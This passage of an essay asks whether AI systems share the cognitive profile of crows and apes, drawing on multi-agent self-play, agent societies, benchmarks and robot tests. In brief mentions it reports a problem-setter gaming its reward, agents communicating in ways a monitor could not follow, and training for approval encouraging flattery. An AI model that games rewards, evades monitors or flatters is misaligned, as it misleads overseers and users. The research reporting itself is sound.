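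| 4 | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth was possible because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it, which no real animal could do.

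With the standard settings, the agents needed 132 million games to reach the fourth stage, which took 34 hours of large-scale computing. A person playing one game a minute without a break would need about 250 years to play that many. Agents went through fewer stages when their training worlds varied less.

Lemurs from larger groups had done better only on a social task, but in hide-and-seek, competition led agents to use tools because tools helped them beat their opponents. This matters for the social intelligence hypothesis because it suggests that social pressure can reward skill with objects, at least when objects can help an agent win.

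But the skill may be useful only in that contest. To test this, Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tasks and, on most of them, let the whole network keep learning. They compared these agents with others that started from scratch and others that had practised exploring unfamiliar situations.

| New task | Effect of practice at hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than practice at exploring |
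| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Find the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Build a shelter around an object | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

The shelter result is especially strong evidence against the idea that the agents had learned general building skills. Hiders had built shelters in millions of games, yet that experience did not help them build one for a different purpose. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents could reuse some of what they had learned to perceive, but that their skills were too closely tied to the original game. They also doubted that this version of hide-and-seek would produce a seventh stage.

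### Sharing rewards with relatives

Agents in hide-and-seek were either full allies or full opponents. Animals share more genes with some companions than with others, and natural selection can favour helping a close relative at a cost to oneself. An earlier paper, *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), had proposed rewarding agents for the survival and reproduction of their genes. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a string of artificial genes and the reward

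own payoff + *h* × the other agent's payoff

where *h* is the share of genes that the two have in common. Suppose that helping costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 3.

| | Own payoff | Reward if *h* = 0.75 | Reward if *h* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Only the other agent helps | 3 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Only this agent helps | −1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

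Helping earns more than refusing when *h* is 0.75, whatever the other agent does, but less when *h* is 0.25. In general, it earns more when *h* times the benefit is greater than the cost, a condition biologists call Hamilton's rule.

Rosseau and colleagues tested 64 agents, one for every combination of six two-valued genes. The agents could recognise one another but did not know which of the others were their relatives. They learned to help opponents related closely enough for Hamilton's rule to favour helping, and without the shared reward none of them helped. This kind of reward also allows relationships that fixed teams do not, such as an agent cooperating with two others that are enemies of each other.

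The agents had only two actions, so they had little room for new strategies. Rosseau and colleagues expect an arms race to develop in a richer world where agents find food, fight and reproduce, but left that experiment for later.

### Learning to copy an expert

The cultural intelligence hypothesis assumes that an animal has companions it can learn from. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, created such companions for agents in a simulated landscape. An agent earned points for visiting spheres in a hidden order that changed each episode. A random guess at the order of four spheres is right one time in three. Some of the time, the agent was accompanied by a scripted expert that had been given the order.

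In a simple version of this world, the agents went through four phases:

1. They moved around without scoring much.
2. They learned to follow the expert.
3. They learned to remember the route and continue after the expert had left.
4. They learned to find the order by trial and error without the expert, and then followed it slightly more efficiently than the expert did.

Agents that never met an expert learned only to avoid the spheres. Following others was therefore a step towards learning alone, much as the cultural intelligence hypothesis proposes for apes. But the agents took this step during the training of a single network, whereas the hypothesis is about selection over many generations.

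The researchers also had to give the agents a lot of help. Agents without memory scored nothing, as did agents trained without an extra exercise in predicting the expert's position. This exercise may correspond to the attention that young animals naturally pay to others. Agents trained with the expert always present learned to follow it but remembered the route poorly.

When two routes were equally good, the trained agents' completed circuits matched the expert's direction in all 1,000 tests. The agents also copied an expert that demonstrated the wrong order, and kept making the same mistakes after it left. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with experts that were nearly always right, and suggest that a mixture of good and bad experts might teach agents which ones to copy.

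In Muthukrishna's model, knowledge accumulated over generations only if copying was accurate. These agents copied accurately, but they had no next generation to pass their improvements to.

### Why inventions did not build on one another

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, including Leibo, 2024) proposes combining several kinds of social pressure to achieve "compounding innovation", in which each invention creates opportunities for further ones. Multi-agent algorithms "still fail" at this, according to the paper, which describes three parts of social life that might help.

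The first social pressure is living among others, even strangers, because competition for resources pushes agents to try something new. But these arms races can stop producing new strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, highly skilled players tend to be left with a few strategies that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Lasting relationships are the second part, because they make alliances, deception and learning from others worthwhile. But copying is often easier than inventing, and if too many agents copy, there will be few inventions to copy.

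The third part is the formation of larger units out of smaller ones, as when cells formed bodies or insects formed colonies. These units can coordinate their members and divide work among them, but the members often become simpler. The specialised castes of some social insects, for example, have smaller brains. A group could therefore become more intelligent while its individual members become less so.

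Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think humans escaped these limits through language, which let groups store knowledge outside any single brain and reorganise themselves quickly. They expect a system that combines all the mechanisms to do better than any one of them alone, which is plausible, though they had not built such a system.

### Self-play in language models

Language models have an advantage over the hide-and-seek agents because they begin self-play with a great deal of human knowledge from pretraining. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves, then tested them on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

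| Model | Earlier training | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base model | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base model | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B | Base model | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Also trained to follow instructions | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Also trained to reason | 60.4% | 61.8% |

This is much better transfer than in hide-and-seek, since none of the games taught mathematics. But the two models that had already received further training gained only 1.4 to 2 percentage points. One likely explanation is that the games mainly taught base models to make better use of what they had learned in pretraining, which these two models could already do.

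Liu and colleagues also tested whether the opponent's improvement mattered. A model that trained against a fixed opponent went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. In self-play, the model won slightly more than half its games against a recent version of itself, so the games remained difficult. This is good evidence that a model can learn more from an opponent that adapts than from a fixed one. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model also helped less than self-play, raising the smaller Qwen model's average to 39.7%.

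Self-play can also involve a kind of cooperation, in which one role sets problems for the other. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model invented programming problems and then tried to solve them. A computer ran the programs to check the answers. The problem-setter's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeded or always failed. For a problem solved in two of eight attempts, the reward was 0.75, and for one solved in seven it was 0.125.

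Training on these problems raised the mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points. The "zero" in the title means that the researchers supplied no problems or answers for this stage, though the models had already been pretrained on human text.

Later researchers found such gains hard to sustain. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write mathematical proofs that a computer could check. Over long runs, the problem-setter learned to earn its reward by setting needlessly complicated problems, more than 80% of which had conclusions made up of statements joined by "or". Solving them did little to help the solver with the problems the researchers cared about.

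Bailey and colleagues added a third role, a guide that scored each new problem for clarity and relevance. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each. But the smaller model had practised on those 3,323 problems throughout, so the comparison shows the value of long, well-directed practice, not transfer to new tasks.

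Artificial agents in self-play can also go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that a problem-setter can produce varied problems within each round and still return to the same kinds over successive rounds. Problems that look different may also require the same reasoning. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a different form of self-play improved a model's test scores for three rounds before they levelled off.

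The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study that treats collapse as the normal outcome unless developers control what enters the training data and tie the reward to something real. Animals have no equivalent of the first safeguard, but survival and reproduction provide a version of the second, because an animal that can fool a rival with a deceptive signal will still starve if it cannot find food.

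Transfer may also depend on the kinds of reasoning that training rewards. *Stratagem* (2026) reports that ordinary self-play tends to teach game-specific tricks. The researchers gave more weight to games in which the model's reasoning was adaptive and could apply elsewhere, and found improvements in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. They selected for generality directly instead of relying on competition to produce it.

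### Societies of language-model agents

Other researchers put many language models into a shared world to see what kind of society develops. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents on a grid had to gather energy, could reproduce, and died after a limited time. They could also write texts that other agents could read and change, even after the writer had died. The agents developed cooperative norms, divided up work and tried to set up governments. Some texts led to branching families of later versions, which the researchers consider consistent with cumulative culture.

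Another language model analysed the records and identified most of these patterns, so the findings depend partly on its interpretations. The agents had also learned about norms and governments from human text. Their society shows what they can do with that knowledge under scarcity, but it is weak evidence that scarcity and social contact could produce such behaviour in agents without that knowledge.

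Life in this society also didn't change the agents' parameters. The store of texts could grow, and an agent could learn from it in context, but the next agent started with the same network. In the cultural intelligence hypothesis, by contrast, accumulated skills change which brains selection favours. Developers could create a similar loop by training new models on the texts earlier societies wrote.

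*GlossoGen* (2026), a study of the languages such agents invent, concludes that current language models already have the foundations for cumulative cultural evolution. If so, the failure that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues described in 2024 may not last. The agents also began communicating in ways that an outside monitor could not follow, although the experiment did not reward secrecy.

Large societies of AI agents already exist outside the laboratory. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, millions of them post, comment and vote. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) distinguishes interaction from socialisation, which requires agents to adapt to the society they are in. A large population alone does not create the social pressure that biologists mean, just as living in a large flock may require little of a bird.

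### Whether the same environment would produce the same minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even if researchers fully recreated the social life of early humans or apes, the result would not resemble a human mind. They make this case in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They doubt that even evolution would repeat itself if it started again from something like a jellyfish. Replacing natural selection with gradient descent makes the same outcome even less likely, because the two store what they learn differently. A genome of about 750 megabytes has to specify how to build a whole brain, so natural selection strongly favours compact solutions. Making an animal a real friend may take less information than storing instructions for faking friendship in every situation. Gradient descent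 adjusts billions of parameters directly and can store a vast number of separate patterns, so it could produce friendly behaviour without friendship.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most evolved animals do not have human motives, and that male lions routinely kill other males' cubs. This is a strong argument against expecting a simulated tribe to develop human motives.

The argument gives less reason to doubt that AI will develop similar abilities. Crows and apes have different brains and social lives, yet both can solve problems with tools, so at least some abilities do not require exactly the same history. Systems with many different motives can plan well, but any system that learns a task requiring planning will be rewarded for planning. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves accept that predicting human text takes "some form of intelligence", and they credit the language models of 2024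 with some ability to imagine, predict and plan.

Their point about storage still matters for abilities. A network with room for many separate patterns might master a contest without learning anything general. That would explain why hide-and-seek agents could build shelters in the game but gained no advantage when building one outside it.

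## Whether AI without these pressures should share the animal profile

Someone who doubts that AI will resemble crows and apes could argue as follows:

1. Pressures such as group life and difficult foraging produced the convergent cognitive profile.
2. AI training lacks those pressures.
3. An ability appears only where the pressure for it acted.
4. So we should not expect AI to share the profile.

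The first two claims are doubtful, since biologists have not established which pressures produced the abilities, and AI training has rough counterparts to some of those pressures. But the argument depends most on the word "only". Even if group life made apes better planners, an AI that never lived in a group might learn to plan another way.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds* (2025), argues that different pressures produce different minds. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, among allies and enemies. Language models learn first by imitating human text, then by earning rewards on set tasks, and increasingly from what users like. Karpathy therefore expects animals to have strong drives for survival and status, and models to guess at what a task rewards and to seek approval. Karpathy also expects models to be more uneven in ability than animals. An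 animal that fails at a task may die, which favours general intelligence, but a model that cannot count the letters in "strawberry" faces no such consequence.

Karpathy's argument about motives is convincing, because rewarding a system for approval encourages flattery. His argument about generality is overstated. Animals die from failing at tasks that matter in their own lives, and selection does not act on the rest. Alaskan chickadees, for example, remember places better than their southern relatives do, but are no better at remembering colours. Karpathy does not claim that models lack animals' abilities, and he accepts that human writing connects models to animal intelligence.

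### Other routes to an ability

Some animals are exceptions to the rule that an ability needs its own selection pressure. Captive rooks bend wire into hooks, though nobody has recorded wild rooks using tools. Solitary tortoises can learn from one another.

AI can develop abilities such as tool use under different pressures from those that animals faced. The hide-and-seek agents learned to use ramps because ramps helped them beat opponents, not because they had food to extract. Developers can also train an ability directly. They can reward a model for successful software repairs, whereas natural selection could favor planning in a crow's ancestors only when planning led to more offspring.

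The third route is text written by people who already have the ability. Recipes, proofs and detective stories record someone's reasoning, and a network that learns some of that reasoning will predict such text better.

Convergence requires lineages to acquire a trait separately, so success by this last route does not count as a new case. If one student copies another's answer, the match does not show that both solved the problem. A language model that plans can show that planning does not require a crow's way of life, but it provides little evidence of how often planning would arise independently.

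Systems that never learned from human text would be better evidence. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. This benchmark is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples. But people designed the puzzles and so chose which abilities to reward.

### Having an ability and using it reliably

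A system can have an ability and still use it badly or only some of the time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this with 544 easy questions in 136 groups, each containing a starting question and three variants that changed details such as names or layout. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong in four tries and at least three of four people got it right.

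They then gave every question to 18 models six times. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. If *c* of the six answers to a question were correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. The group's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A model that answers three questions correctly every time and misses the fourth once scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%, so one slip in 24 answers costs two-thirds of the score.

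| Model | Single tries correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Few of these failures happened because a model lacked an ability altogether. Even the weakest models could solve at least one question in nearly every group, and failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in the same group.

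This looks like the unevenness Karpathy described, but people and animals are unreliable too. The people in the study got 90.8% of the final starting questions right, lower than the single-try score of every model in the table except Flash-Lite. The comparison is rough, because the researchers selected questions that people could answer and some models could not, and the models' scores include the variants. A crow with a 90% chance of success on each trial, like the best one in the planning experiment, would get 16 in a row right only 19% of the time.

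People and models differ more clearly in which kinds of questions are hard for them. On the full set of 315 starting questions, people were most accurate on images (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and following symbolic rules (76%). On the starting questions that remained in the final test, models were most accurate on mathematics and symbols (98%) and least accurate on images (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the rankings for people and models had a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

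About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. This is partly because 58% of the questions included images. But the models also seemed to be limited more by perception than by reasoning. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

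*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap on tasks such as counting regions and tangled loops in an image. The best of six models solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. These results date from July, before the strongest models in the table were released.

### Causal reasoning and the use of a body

Crows show causal reasoning by acting on objects, so robots are the closest comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

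GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

The instructions specified that the laundry belonged in the drum, so the models probably failed because cloth is hard to see and grip and changes shape when the robot moves it. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models control a body than of how well they understand cause and effect.

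Real robots have had similarly mixed results. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models operated a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts. One task required the robot to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach, much as ravens had to pull up string to get meat.

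Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in the company's index, two general language models now rank above every system designed specifically to control robots, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Text and images may therefore teach a model much about handling objects, though these models may also have had training closer to the tasks.

How a model is connected to a robot also affects what it can do. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separate controller already trained to move the robot. If the same model fails through one controller but succeeds through another, the failure alone cannot show that it lacks causal reasoning, though Barton and Barrett would doubt that an ability can be separated from the body that uses it.

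Researchers have also built AI tests directly from animal experiments. The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated arena with tests in ten categories of animal cognition. Its makers held a competition in which entrants did not know the tests in advance. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best systems did significantly worse than a human child in every category except food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity. Those systems came before today's language models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

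### Planning and adapting to new situations

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test of how well a system adapts to something unfamiliar, using small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules the player discovered earlier. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so trying everything at random earns little.

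People could solve every game. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%.

| System and month of report in 2026 | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal, who also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2%. In that set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the other the software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next.

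An animal normally remembers what it was trying to do a moment ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found in July that an older model did far better when it kept its reasoning and could compress a long history. Part of the model's apparent inability to adapt was forgetting caused by the software running it.

A low score shows what a particular system could do in a particular set-up, but it is weak evidence that a whole way of training cannot produce an ability. In March, someone could have cited the scores below 1% as evidence that flexibility requires an animal's history of foraging or competition, but six months later GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

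ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking their state and planning its moves. This comes close to the imagination and planning that researchers look for in crows. But the games don't advance until the player moves, while the crows had to choose a tool well before they could use it. The crows also needed long training before their test, while the model had to learn each game's rules as it played.

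The high scores may partly reflect direct training. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers' models had learned from puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used those puzzles' number-to-colour code without being given it. If developers have since trained models on many interactive puzzle games, the new games are more familiar to the models than they look. The models would still have the ability, but the test would be weaker evidence that they can adapt to any new situation.

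A system can do well on ARC-AGI-3 without changing its parameters during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on a model that anyone can download, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The agents tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs. They learned only through these notes and in-context learning, and had no separately trained exploration strategy.

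Language models have also done well on tests based on experiments with rats and mice. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine of these experiments into maps made of text symbols. The models could move forward, turn or stay still, and had to discover the goal from rewards. In one maze, food lay in four of eight arms, and the model had to visit those four without revisiting any.

| | All nine tests | Eight-armed maze |
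|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% | 100% |
| Rodents (approximate) | 78.9% | 70% |
| Best downloadable model | 68.0% | 10% |
| Random moves | 38.0% | not given |

This does not show that the model navigates better than a mouse. Bugaud estimated the rodents' figures from published experiments that used other procedures and measures. The models could see a map from above, and their overall scores use the best of three ways of presenting each test. They may also have read descriptions of these famous experiments. The gap between models in the maze is more informative. Neither kind of model had an animal's need to remember where it had already fed, yet one solved the problem and the other hardly ever did.

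### Self-control and reasoning about other minds

In a test of self-control, an animal may have to resist reaching straight for food, while a language model may have to avoid giving a familiar answer. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version it was given. These errors made up less than 1% of all the answers, but most of the questions were not designed to elicit them.

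A model that thinks for longer may be better at rejecting its first answer. This could partly explain why more reasoning effort helped so much on the mathematics and symbols questions, many of which required a model to follow an instruction that went against its usual way of writing. But longer reasoning also helps with ordinary calculation, so the result does not isolate the effect of self-control.

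Tests of delayed gratification are harder to transfer from animals to AI. A raven that gives up food now for better food later has to resist hunger, which a model doesn't have. Researchers could train a model to prefer early rewards and then test whether it can wait for larger ones, but they would be adding a temptation that animals already have.

The social intelligence hypothesis makes its clearest prediction about understanding other minds, but the evidence there is the hardest to interpret. If social skill requires a social life, language models should be worse at reasoning about what others know than about objects. Bugaud notes that researchers have given models tests of this kind designed for people. But stories about characters with mistaken beliefs are common in human writing, and a model that tends to answer the familiar version of a puzzle might also answer the familiar version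 of a story.

The lemur experiment suggests a better test because it relied on the animals' behavior rather than on language. A similar test for AI would put a model in an unfamiliar situation where it can succeed only by acting on what another agent has or has not seen. Hide-and-seek agents did something like this when they stayed out of the seekers' sight, but they could have learned which positions earned points without representing what a seeker knew.

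### Whether the abilities go together

As with primate species, a single score can capture much of the variation in language models' abilities. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component captured 90% of the variation in five test scores across 19 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten tests across 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which put the figure at 65.6%.

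These results seem to show that AI shares the way animal abilities vary together, as well as some of the abilities. But a general factor could arise just because newer models are larger and have better training data. Suppose each of five test scores has a correlation of 0.9 with the resources that went into a model, and the scores have nothing else in common. Any two scores will then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With equal correlations, the share of variation that the first component captures is

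(1 + 4 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.85

One component would account for 85% of the variation even if learning one skill didn't improve another. Larger brains could produce the same pattern in primates.

A general factor describes differences between models, so it is also compatible with the unevenness Karpathy described, which is between one model's own abilities. If one model scores 60% on mathematics and 30% on vision, and another scores 90% and 60%, the second is better at both, but each is much weaker at vision than at mathematics.

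How strongly abilities correlate also depends on the choice of tests. The five tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cover general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and none requires a model to act in a physical world. Even among written tests, the same paper reports almost no correlation (0.04) between writing programs and answering hard general-knowledge questions.

### Which differences the missing pressures explain

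| Difference from animals | Explanation from missing pressures | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in seeing and counting | Models never had to find food or notice predators | Most training uses text |
| Clumsy handling of objects | Models have no history of extracting food | Models have little experience of movement or poor control software |
| Forgetting between moves | Models have no food stores or allies to remember | The software discards earlier reasoning |
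| Failures on easy questions | Failure is never fatal | Training covers some tasks much better than others |
| No hunger or fear, and a tendency to flatter | Models have no body to keep alive, and training rewards approval | No equally good alternative |

The other explanation is clearly a better account of forgetting, since changing the software removed most of the problem. It is probably also a better account of the difficulty with handling objects, because the success rate on XDOF's tasks doubled in two months and depends on how a model controls the robot.

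Both explanations fit the visual errors, but missing pressures cannot explain why models differ so much. On Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.0 percentage points lower on questions with images than on questions without them, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.4 points lower. Neither model's training included an animal's need to find food, so the difference must come from something else, such as their training data or how they process images.

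Data and pressure are hard to separate, as a defender of the argument could point out, because training on more images also rewards a network for seeing well. But this reply uses "pressure" to mean anything that training rewards. Under that definition, the argument amounts to little more than the claim that networks become good at what they practise, and developers can add a missing pressure whenever they like. The stronger claim is that the abilities require features of animal life such as rivals, scarce food or a dangerous climate. The results on planning and adapting to new games count against that claim.

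To support the stronger claim, researchers would need to find a gap that persists after a model gets better data, vision and controls, and that closes only when training adds one of these features. The self-play experiments come closest, since reasoning improved more against an opponent that adapted than against a fixed one. They show that a social pressure can help, but they don't establish that a model needs it.

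The argument is strongest for motives. A crow carries the right tool to a device because it wants the meat inside, and its ancestors left more offspring when such desires kept them fed. A language model can learn to make an equally good plan because training rewarded plans that worked, without coming to want anything the plan obtains.
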